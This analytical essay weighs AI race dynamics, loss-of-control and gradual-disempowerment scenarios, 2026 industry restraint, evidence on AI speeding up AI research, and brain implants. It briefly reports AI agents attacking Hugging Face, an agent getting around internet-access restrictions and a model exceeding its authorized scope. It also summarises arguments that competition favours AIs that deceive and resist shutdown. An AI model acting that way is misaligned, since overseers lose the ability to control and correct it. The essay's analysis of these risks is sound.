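Hendrycks and colleagues share this worry, even though they rely on rivalry to deter a takeover. They warn that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of more than 10% of losing control rather than fall behind. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set a limit of three in a million on the risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They argue that American scientists could be this cautious because Germany had already been defeated.

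### Losing control without a single winner

Competition could also harm people gradually, after many powerful AIs are in use. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argues that AIs will evolve much as organisms do. Natural selection requires variation, inheritance, and traits that affect how many copies survive. AI meets these conditions because developers build many different systems and base new ones on old ones, and customers adopt those that work best. Hendrycks expects companies and armies under pressure to favour AIs that gain resources, resist being switched off, and deceive people when it helps them win.

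Human choices drive this kind of selection, and people have used them to breed wolves into mostly friendly dogs. Developers likewise have reasons to prefer obedient AIs. Hendrycks answers that a company under intense competition cannot choose freely. If a less scrupulous AI earns more, a company that refuses to use it may lose customers to one that does. This is plausible where misconduct is profitable and hard to detect, but courts and regulators can make misconduct unprofitable, as they do with fraud. The argument is therefore better evidence that competition creates pressure towards selfish AIs than that such AIs will eventually prevail.

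*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, describes a loss of control in which no AI has to seek power or deceive anyone. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose that reason to respond to people's wishes.

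The changes could reinforce one another. Companies that depend little on human workers could use their wealth to influence laws, and AI-produced culture could persuade people to accept the result. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies might become like an oil state, whose rulers can ignore their citizens because they do not rely on them for taxes. Any country or company that kept people in charge would risk falling behind competitors that did not.

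One reply is that people would still own the AIs and could still vote. Pensioners in many democracies have considerable political power although most no longer work. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that property and voting rights depend on governments to enforce them, and that these governments would rely less and less on people. Pensioners also live among workers who expect to retire, so they are imperfect evidence about a society where hardly anyone works. The scenario would probably take years or decades, which gives voters time to respond, but each step might look harmless enough that they don't.

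Neither case requires a single AI, company or state to win. Hundreds of AIs could compete fiercely while people lost their income and influence. Evidence that rivals can keep up with the leader, such as the short lags between today's AI developers, therefore counts against a singleton but not against this kind of harm.

Competition might still protect people if some of the competitors value them. An AI that harmed people could lose its trading partners, much as a country can face sanctions for abuses that don't directly affect the countries imposing them. But this requires a powerful party to care about people, and others to need its trade badly enough to join in. If people had nothing left to offer and no strong ally, rivalry between AIs would not protect them.

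### Attempts at restraint in 2026

Events in 2026 partly tested whether rivals can hold themselves back. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this promise in a new version in February. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the race model predicts, since in that model a leader can take more precautions when its lead is larger.

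OpenAI's behaviour in the summer fits the model less well. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It paused more training in September, when an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in tests. OpenAI had no guarantee that its competitors would wait. But these pauses followed alarming incidents or test results, and a company can stop briefly to fix a fault and still keep competing.

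On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for wider restraint in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting in evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

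Others with influence over the pace were less sympathetic. Jensen Huang dismissed talk of a singularity, and his company sells more chips when its customers expand faster. President Donald Trump rejected new guardrails within days of Amodei's essay. Later that month, the Associated Press quoted him as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

Governments and companies did agree on some measures. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China about advanced AI. Four days later, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce it. METR's redacted November study showed that outsiders could access a leading company's internal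 data.

These measures might make accidents easier to discover, but none of them limits how fast a company may develop AI. Anthropic itself finished training three new models between July and October. Amodei's first proposal made the most progress, probably because a company can admit evaluators without falling behind. A company that slows down is more likely to fall behind, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promised to slow down alone.

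Even a successful agreement to slow AI progress might only delay an intelligence explosion. If one were four years away, halving the rate of progress would delay it by another four years. Researchers could use that time to make AI safer, and governments could use it to negotiate stricter limits, but rivals would have to keep to the slower pace throughout, even as the reward for breaking the agreement grew.

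## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their models now speed up the development of new ones. The size of the speedup is hard to establish because the companies publish little of their data and people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them.

### Trials with software developers

The first careful experiment, which METR ran in early 2025, found that experienced developers of open-source software took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. The 16 developers completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

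These developers knew their projects very well, so the AI could tell them little they didn't already know, and the tools have improved enormously since. The 19% figure is therefore out of date. The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured still matters, because much of the later evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them, and these developers were wrong even about whether it sped them up or slowed them down.

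METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) covers a follow-up that began in August 2025. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both estimates were also consistent with no effect. METR suspected the true gains were larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI, so the data probably left out many of the tasks where AI helped most. This problem gets worse as AI improves, because a randomized trial needs people willing to work without it.

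Surveys avoid that problem, but they rely on the kind of self-assessment that failed in the first trial. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, in the section on automated research. METR (2026) reviewed the section in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommended a larger survey and other measures that would give earlier warning.

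### Benchmark tasks and real research

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. Length is how long the task takes a skilled person, not the AI. METR combined several sets of tasks to cover a wide range of lengths. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes one set of software tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds, and another of research problems on which most experts make progress in eight hours.

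The horizon at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and in METR's January 2026 figures it had doubled about every three months since 2024. By spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate and about three hours at an 80% success rate. METR considers its tasks too easy to measure horizons beyond 16 hours reliably.

Ramez Naam, the futurist who earlier argued that designing minds gets harder as they become more intelligent, thinks these figures greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. In a September 2026 guest post on Noahpinion, he used data OpenAI had just published about its own research. OpenAI grouped tasks by how long they would take a person and recorded how often its models completed them with and without help. Even on tasks of less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help only 86% of the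 time. Their 80% horizon was roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of the year, and July was no better than the average.

Naam returned to the subject in November, with newer data from OpenAI and a similar chart from Google. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the AI's tools. The table compares these real-world horizons with benchmark results and forecasts. Some of the estimates use a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). AI 2027 is a scenario from 2025 in which Daniel Kokotajlo and others describe an intelligence explosion.

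| Basis | Model or date | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's benchmark tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 hours |
| ECI score | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 hours |
| ECI score | GPT-6 Astra | 11 hours |
| AI 2027 forecast | July 2026 | 11 hours |
| Research tasks at OpenAI | July 2026 | 15 minutes |
| Research tasks at OpenAI, adjusted | November update | 16 minutes |
| Work tasks at Google | Autumn 2026 | 9 minutes |

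An AI that did research on its own would have to complete long chains of such tasks. If it has an 86% chance of succeeding at each step and cannot correct its mistakes, it has only about a 5% chance of completing 20 steps, which might amount to five hours of human work. An AI that notices its errors and tries again will do better, but projects that take researchers weeks or months contain hundreds of steps.

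A large gap is not reassuring if the real horizon is growing quickly. In November, Naam put the gap between the ECI-based estimate and OpenAI's adjusted figure at 33-fold, or about five doublings. If the horizon doubled every four months, work at OpenAI would catch up with the estimate in 20 months. Naam's more important evidence is that OpenAI's horizon hardly changed from January to July and grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

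### Objections to Naam's comparison

Naam's comparison measures time in two different ways. METR's task lengths are the times that generally skilled programmers need, and an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times faster. Naam accepts this but replies that the gaps he finds, 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google, are larger than tenfold. However, a tenfold correction would leave gaps of only three- or fourfold.

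The success rate he chose also makes a big difference. Mythos Preview's horizon on METR's tasks is at least five times as long at 50% as at 80%, and a lower success rate would probably lengthen the horizons at OpenAI and Google too. Neither rate is correct for every purpose, since the 80% horizon is more relevant when an AI works unsupervised and the 50% horizon is more relevant when a person will check its work.

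Naam's measure also counts a task as a failure if a researcher had to step in. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. If a researcher spends 20 minutes helping an agent finish a task that would have taken a person six hours, the research has still gone much faster, even though the agent did not work independently.

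OpenAI's researchers also gave their agents more complex and longer-running tasks as the year went on. Two tasks that would each take a person an hour can differ greatly in how hard they are for an AI, so if researchers delegated the hard ones more often over time, the agents could have improved even though their success rate stayed flat.

Other figures from OpenAI did rise. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents used more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. For every eight hours of human work, agents did 3.1 working days' worth. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though researchers also had more computing power to run them. None of these figures measures progress. Agents can spend many hours on work that nobody uses, and OpenAI's researchers still rarely asked agents to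 do high-level planning.

Conditions at OpenAI may also differ from those elsewhere. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that Anthropic's engineers get a larger speed-up from AI than OpenAI's engineers do, and that OpenAI's engineers get a substantially larger one than Google DeepMind's. This is a guess, but the possible difference means that OpenAI's data cannot establish how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic.

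Naam's data are therefore good evidence that AI could not run a research programme alone in 2026, but weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up a programme that people run.

### How weak Naam thinks the loop is

Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects it to do so autonomously at some point. He doubts this will lead to runaway self-improvement without a major conceptual breakthrough. He calculates from current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

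His reason is that improving AI faces diminishing returns at every step. Suppose a loop sustains itself at a strength of 1, where each gain in capability leads to another gain of the same size. If the loop has to become 5 to 10 times stronger to reach that point, its present strength is between 0.1 and 0.2. A 10-point gain from human research would then lead to another 1 to 2 points through better AI researchers, and those would lead to another 0.1 to 0.4. Continued indefinitely, the gains would add up to between 11.1 and 12.5 points.

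Cunningham and colleagues had also found the loop too weak to sustain itself. Their estimate was about 0.6, which they thought was probably too high. The difference between 0.6 and 0.1 shows how uncertain such calculations are. Naam says that he could well be wrong, as other forecasters who underestimated AI have been, and that people should update his numbers as better data arrive.

An obvious way to strengthen the loop is to run far more copies of each model. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that this mainly increases speed. A large group of agents can solve many problems sooner, but in the experiments he reviews, adding agents soon stops helping the group solve harder problems. If he is right, the parallelization penalty in the growth models is more severe than most forecasts of an explosion assume. But experiments with about 100 agents are weak evidence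 about what a million could do, and OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been a famous open question about fluid flow, is widely attributed to a large group of agents.

### Research that AI runs

Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested how well AI does research on its own. They took two unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and asked each paper's authors to write down their main research questions. Then they gave each question to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, computing power for experiments, and access to the web. The original authors, who had spent months on the same problems, reviewed the results. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents cannot have seen the answers in training or found them online.

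The authors rejected both papers. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, one scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents could read the literature, set up the computers, run hundreds of experiments and write up the results without help, but they lacked judgement. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that the agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. Automated reviews pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

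Both agents also stopped before spending half of their money, and one declared its project finished seven hours early. A similar run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions did no better.

The study included only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the problem. Companies have since trained stronger models, so the study is best read as evidence about AI in mid-2026. Its most useful finding is that the agents did well at work that someone could specify in advance, which is also the kind that benchmarks measure, but still had difficulty with other parts of research.

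Dwarkesh Patel expects this weakness to disappear quickly. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Noah Smith quotes Patel's argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved very suddenly. Patel credits that improvement to AI's persistence and its ability to exploit many easy opportunities. However, a mathematician or a program can check a proof, while it may take months of experiments to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing. The agents in the Kirgis study were also far from persistent, though a better model might be.

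In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude does most of the work under human supervision. Naam points out that Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the tasks in Anthropic's chart but completes none autonomously. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

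The share rose sharply, from under 1% to 26% in six months. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. But any share that starts near zero can grow quickly at first, and the last tasks to automate may be much harder than the first.

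The share of work that AI leads also does not directly measure how much AI speeds up research. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The speedup could be larger if Claude also helped with the remaining 74%, or smaller if people spent a lot of time checking Claude's work.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is already accelerating AI research comes from inside Anthropic. METR was there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its report on 5 November. Its researchers could see test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staff numbers, and estimates of how much the company's algorithms had improved. They also interviewed about 15 key employees.

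The main public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The company's scores have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all its evidence, METR judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR's researchers would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

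Anthropic had estimated a slightly lower figure, 1.7, in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz notes that without these models, one could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

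The estimated acceleration depends partly on the date the analyst chooses for the change in pace. When Forecasting AI Futures examined Mythos Preview's score in the spring, different dates gave accelerations from 1.86 to 4.28 times. If METR fixed that date at October 2025 when calculating its confidence interval, the interval leaves out this uncertainty.

METR warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rise look bigger. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with competitors, which a company can do faster than it can advance the frontier. This would help explain why the best public score on the ECI has risen at a steady rate since 2024 while the rise in Anthropic's own scores has sped up.

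The index is also limited to well-specified tasks, so a program or a language model can grade the answers. NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says* reports METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. The agents in the Kirgis study failed on tasks of this kind. An AI company could therefore double its rate of progress on benchmarks without doubling its rate of progress towards an AI that can direct research.

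### What caused the acceleration

METR guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. It is confident that the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used for training. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez says that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted so long. METR likewise thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

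A new training method can speed up AI progress for a while even if people do all the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight lines and accelerating curves to four measures of AI capability and compared how well they predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures had clearly accelerated, and Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives a reason to expect such a boost to fade. Developers can increase spending on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind these models, very quickly while it is a small part of their computing budget, but not once it is a large part.

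Spending could explain some of Anthropic's acceleration too. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing for himself, reports in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that some sceptics attribute Anthropic's progress to investment in computing power, which has grown even faster than its models' abilities. The economists Garicano and Imas find that increased spending and other inputs appear to account for much of the recent acceleration in AI. METR's finding about training doesn't fully rule out this explanation, because AI companies also use computing power for experiments and for running the AI that does research.

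METR may have had good answers, but Anthropic's redactions removed much of the reasoning behind the 80%. In its full report of about 100 pages, METR acknowledges that readers must trust its judgement more than is ideal, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to interpret some of the data. The 80% is therefore an informed guess, made by people with unusual access, that outsiders cannot check.

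Some of the public evidence comes from informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these polls very weak evidence. People answered them with little thought, and a faster engineer does not make the company faster by the same amount.

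METR also looked for bottlenecks likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments, and found no significant ones. This counts against Thorstad and others who expect bottlenecks to appear early. But METR is not confident in the finding, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

The finding may also be compatible with a bottleneck in other kinds of work. Transformer argues that AI can generate its own training data for mathematics and code, where checking an answer is easier than finding one, but that other fields may need data from people or from real-world use. Twelve months of rapid progress in coding would not settle whether they do.

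### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, Anthropic crosses it when two conditions hold:

- Overall progress in capabilities is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

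Anthropic plans by then to have much stronger security against theft of its models and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. In an August 2026 risk report, it stated that its models had not crossed the threshold. METR read both the public and private versions of the report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Shortly before METR's study came out, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the definition.

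Whether it has already done so depends on how one reads the second condition. One reading counts only the acceleration that AI caused. A rate of 1.9 times the old one is an increase of 0.9. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it added 0.72, and AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one. (The Haiku 5.5 document also gives a figure of 1.7, but for the total acceleration up to an earlier date.) On this reading, Anthropic is still below 2. The same calculation gives 1.4 and 2.4 at the ends of METR's confidence interval, so the threshold is well inside the range.

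Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and has not seen the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has probably passed the policy's threshold. On her reading, the total must double and AI must be the main plausible reason, but AI need not account for a full doubling by itself, so METR's best guess of about 2 would be enough. The comparison is still inexact, because METR compared the new rate with the average over an earlier period, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate.

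Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands relative to the threshold.

### Why a speed-up is not yet a runaway

Cotra argues that a doubling of the overall rate of progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. AI capabilities depend on both training compute and better algorithms. If each normally supplies half of the progress, and the contribution from compute stays the same, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, which matter equally in Cotra's simple model. If computing power for experiments follows its previous trend, researchers must therefore do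 nine times as much work to make algorithms improve three times as fast.

Cotra raises her estimate to about tenfold, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Her estimate is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but the match only weakly supports it, since METR gives those reports little weight and her own figure could be far off.

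The table extends her example to faster rates of progress, leaving out the extra effort needed because ideas get harder to find.

| Overall progress | Progress in algorithms | Speed-up of researchers' work |
|---|---|---|
| Old rate | Old rate | None |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 4 times | 7 times | 49 times |
| 8 times | 15 times | 225 times |

AI that makes researchers nine times as fast only doubles overall progress, and doubling it again takes a 49-fold speed-up. This is a reason to expect strong resistance to runaway progress even when AI is extremely useful. But if the staff polls were right and the speed-up kept doubling every four months, it would rise from 9-fold to 49-fold in about ten months. Cotra thinks this kind of compounding is a reasonable default expectation, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

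Her argument and Naam's disagree about the strength of the loop. In the simplest version of the growth models, a loop of constant strength x eventually multiplies the growth from other inputs by

1 / (1 − x)

Naam's estimate of 0.1 to 0.2 for the loop's strength gives a speed-up of only 1.1 to 1.25 times. A speed-up of 1.7 times would need a strength of about 0.4. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 times for the total, with 80% of the increase due to AI, corresponds to strengths between about 0.2 and 0.6. If METR is roughly right, the loop is probably stronger than Naam calculated, but at any of these strengths it would settle at a faster steady rate and would not run away.

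The formula is too simple to rule out a runaway because it treats the strength of the loop as constant. In reality, the loop strengthens as AI takes over more of the research. Better AI also takes time to affect progress, so a speed-up measured today may reflect a weaker loop than the one now operating. A company heading for an intelligence explosion would also pass through a speed-up of 1.7 times, so a single measurement cannot distinguish it from a company whose speed-up will stop there.

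They differ in whether the rate of progress would keep rising if staff and computing power grew no faster than before. A company that stayed at twice its old rate would make 20 years of progress in a decade. If its rate doubled every year, from 2 to 4 to 8 times, it would make 14 years of progress in the first three years. METR's figure of 1.9 is an average over about a year. Anthropic finished training the three newest models used in that figure within roughly three months of one another, which is too short a period to show whether the pace is still increasing.

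## Evidence on a sudden merger of humans and machines

In Kurzweil's version of the Singularity, people merge with their machines by 2045. Faster AI research alone would not bring this about, because the merger also depends on neuroscience and surgery, which have progressed much more slowly than software.

### What would count as a merger

Vance writes in *The Merge* that in Silicon Valley the term means the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. This would require either a link between brain and computer fast enough for the two to think together, or a way to copy a mind into a computer.

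Some people use "merger" more loosely. In a 2017 blog post, Sam Altman wrote that the merge had already begun, since phones direct what people do and social media shape how they feel. People do depend on their devices, and many now hand part of their thinking to AI. But the information still passes through their eyes, ears and fingers, and the AI works just as well for the next user. The same is true of a library, so this looser definition would also count using a library as a merger.

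### Brain implants in 2026

A brain–computer interface (BCI) records brain activity, and software translates it into commands. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, implanted its first device in January 2024. The recipient, Noland Arbaugh, had been paralysed from the neck down for eight years. A surgeon removed a disc of his skull, and a robot inserted fine threads carrying electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement. Arbaugh moves a cursor by thinking about where it should go.

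Few people have implanted brain-computer interfaces (BCIs). A survey by Michelle Patrick-Krueger and colleagues counted 67 people who had received one by the end of 2023. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November. Its participants have paralysis from spinal injuries or from diseases such as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles.

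On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the kind of study a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. Dent (2026) reports in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* that the trial is for people with ALS. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the FDA has not approved the implant itself, and that Neuralink did not say how many people would take part or how long the trial would last.

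Neuralink measures speed with a game in which the user selects squares on a grid. For a grid of N squares,

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / seconds

The best Neuralink users can point about as fast as an able-bodied person with a mouse. In October 2026 the company reported a record of 11.32 bits per second. On a grid of 900 squares, where a correct selection is worth 9.8 bits, that would be slightly more than one correct selection a second. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a summary of the company's announcements, gives 8 to 10 bits per second as the average for an able-bodied person with a mouse.

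This is a great improvement for someone who cannot move, but far less than Musk predicted. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* from August 2024, he expected speeds to reach 100 and then 1,000 bits per second, and perhaps a megabit per second within five years. Arbaugh had reached about 8 bits per second that spring. The record has since risen by roughly 40%, and a megabit per second would be 88,000 times as fast as the new record.

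The implants also have technical problems. Some of Arbaugh's threads pulled out of his brain within weeks, which slowed his cursor, according to Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’*. Only 10% to 15% of his electrodes still worked in August 2024, compared with 39% in the second patient, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink then changed its procedure and says the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants. It also says the device has caused no serious harm, but most of its results come from its own announcements. BrainGate, an older academic project, has an independent record. Daniel Rubin and colleagues found 68 device-related problems among its first 14 participants, six of them serious, but no deaths, brain infections or permanent disabilities.

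Devices that need no surgery are safer but slower or less convenient. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, the same people achieved 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second with the Brainfingers interface and about 5 or 6 with a mouse. Meta has trained a system that uses the magnetic fields around people's heads to work out what they are typing, but each of its nine volunteers had to spend ten hours in a scanner.

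### Ten bits per second

Musk wants a faster link between brains and computers because he thinks people's bodies hold back their minds. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he has said. Zheng and Meister (2024) argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that the mind is slower than the body.

Estimates of human information output measure how quickly people can choose between alternatives. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second, equivalent to one choice a second among 1,024 options. How hard the typist hits the keys does not count, because it doesn't change the text.

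Typing might be slow only because fingers are slow, so Zheng and Meister also look at tasks that separate thinking from moving. In one competition, people study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A champion spent about 5.5 seconds studying a cube that could have been in any of 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions. Identifying one of those positions takes 65 bits, so the champion took in 11.8 bits per second with almost no movement. The world record holder for memorizing a pack of cards took in about 18 bits per second.

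The table applies the typing calculation to several implants, assuming five characters a word and one bit a character.

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking at a comfortable pace | 160 | 13 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 |
| Implant that decodes attempted speech (2023) | 62 | 5 |
| Neuralink, typing with imagined fingers | 40 | 3 |
| Implant that decodes imagined handwriting (2021) | 18 | 1.5 |

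Neuralink's record of 11.32 bits per second therefore doesn't mean that its users have reached the limit for human thought. By the measure that puts typists at 10 bits per second, the company's fastest reported typing comes to about 3. Implants could still become several times faster for communication, but Zheng and Meister say that a telephone would then work just as well for Musk.

The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. Zheng and Meister list rates from about 5 for memorizing binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects. Matt Angle, the head of the implant company Paradromics, accepts a range of 10 to 50. *The restless brain*, a review of research on brain activity, cites estimates of 100 or less for conscious awareness. Even 100 would be far too slow for the merger Musk describes, since a megabit-per-second link would have 10,000 times the capacity its user could fill.

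A more serious objection is that all these figures come from behaviour. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that the brain might contain a faster stream of plans or meanings that never reaches the muscles, and that nobody has measured it. But reading that stream might not speed up communication much. An implant might detect a word that the user is considering, reading silently or trying not to say, so the user would still have to confirm that they meant to say it, which is a slow, conscious choice.

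More electrodes are still useful. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, compares a BCI to a speed camera, which needs a sharp photograph to read a number plate of only a few characters. Paradromics says its device has transmitted more than 200 bits per second in preclinical tests, but this figure measures how much neural data the device can carry, not how fast a person can communicate. Angle also argues that people want to see and move, even if a spoken description would give them enough information to act on. This is a good reason to build better implants for patients, though he accepts that the low rate undermines the idea of BCIs as a route to transcendence.

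Information going into the brain meets a similar obstacle. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom notes that the eye already sends the brain almost 10 million bits per second. The hard part is interpreting that data, so adding another input channel would not help much. He also doubts that people could download knowledge directly, because each brain stores it differently. Jiang makes the same point about skills, arguing that a pattern copied from a pianist's brain would not fit another person's hands, hearing or habits of correcting mistakes. Bostrom concludes that healthy people could get most of an implant's benefits from an external computer, without the risks of surgery.

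### Why a hybrid might lose to pure software

A human merged with a machine would also have to compete with machines alone. An AI company can copy a better model onto thousands of computers within hours, but a brain cannot be copied this way, and a person with an implant would need another operation to get a better one. Vance observes that Arbaugh's implant, for example, was bound to be the worst Neuralink would ever make.

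Suppose a job takes ten hours, and a person must do one hour of it while software does the rest. If software becomes 100 times faster, the person and software together finish in 1.09 hours. Software that can do the whole job finishes in six minutes, about 11 times as fast. This is Thorstad's bottleneck argument with the human as the bottleneck. The comparison applies only once software can do the human's part equally well.

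Chess offers an example of people and machines working together. Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and the next year he played the first major match in which each player could consult a computer. In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, two American amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters who also had computer help. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine mattered more than strength at chess.

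Many writers took this as evidence that people and computers would remain stronger together. In a 2014 tournament, according to Kevin Kelly's book *The Inevitable*, mixed teams won 53 games and engines playing alone won 42. But in 2017 an engine won a similar event without human help. Mixed teams kept an advantage for at least nine years after the amateurs' victory, and perhaps for close to 20 after Deep Blue's. However, the tournaments were small and the entrants used different hardware. In correspondence chess, where players may use engines and have days for each move, nearly all top-level games now end in draws.

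Human partners stopped being useful in mixed chess teams because they could no longer improve on the engine's choices. A faster link to the computer would not have helped, since a chess move takes only a few bits to communicate. Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, and people may stay useful for longer in work without these features, such as choosing research directions, where AI agents still have trouble.

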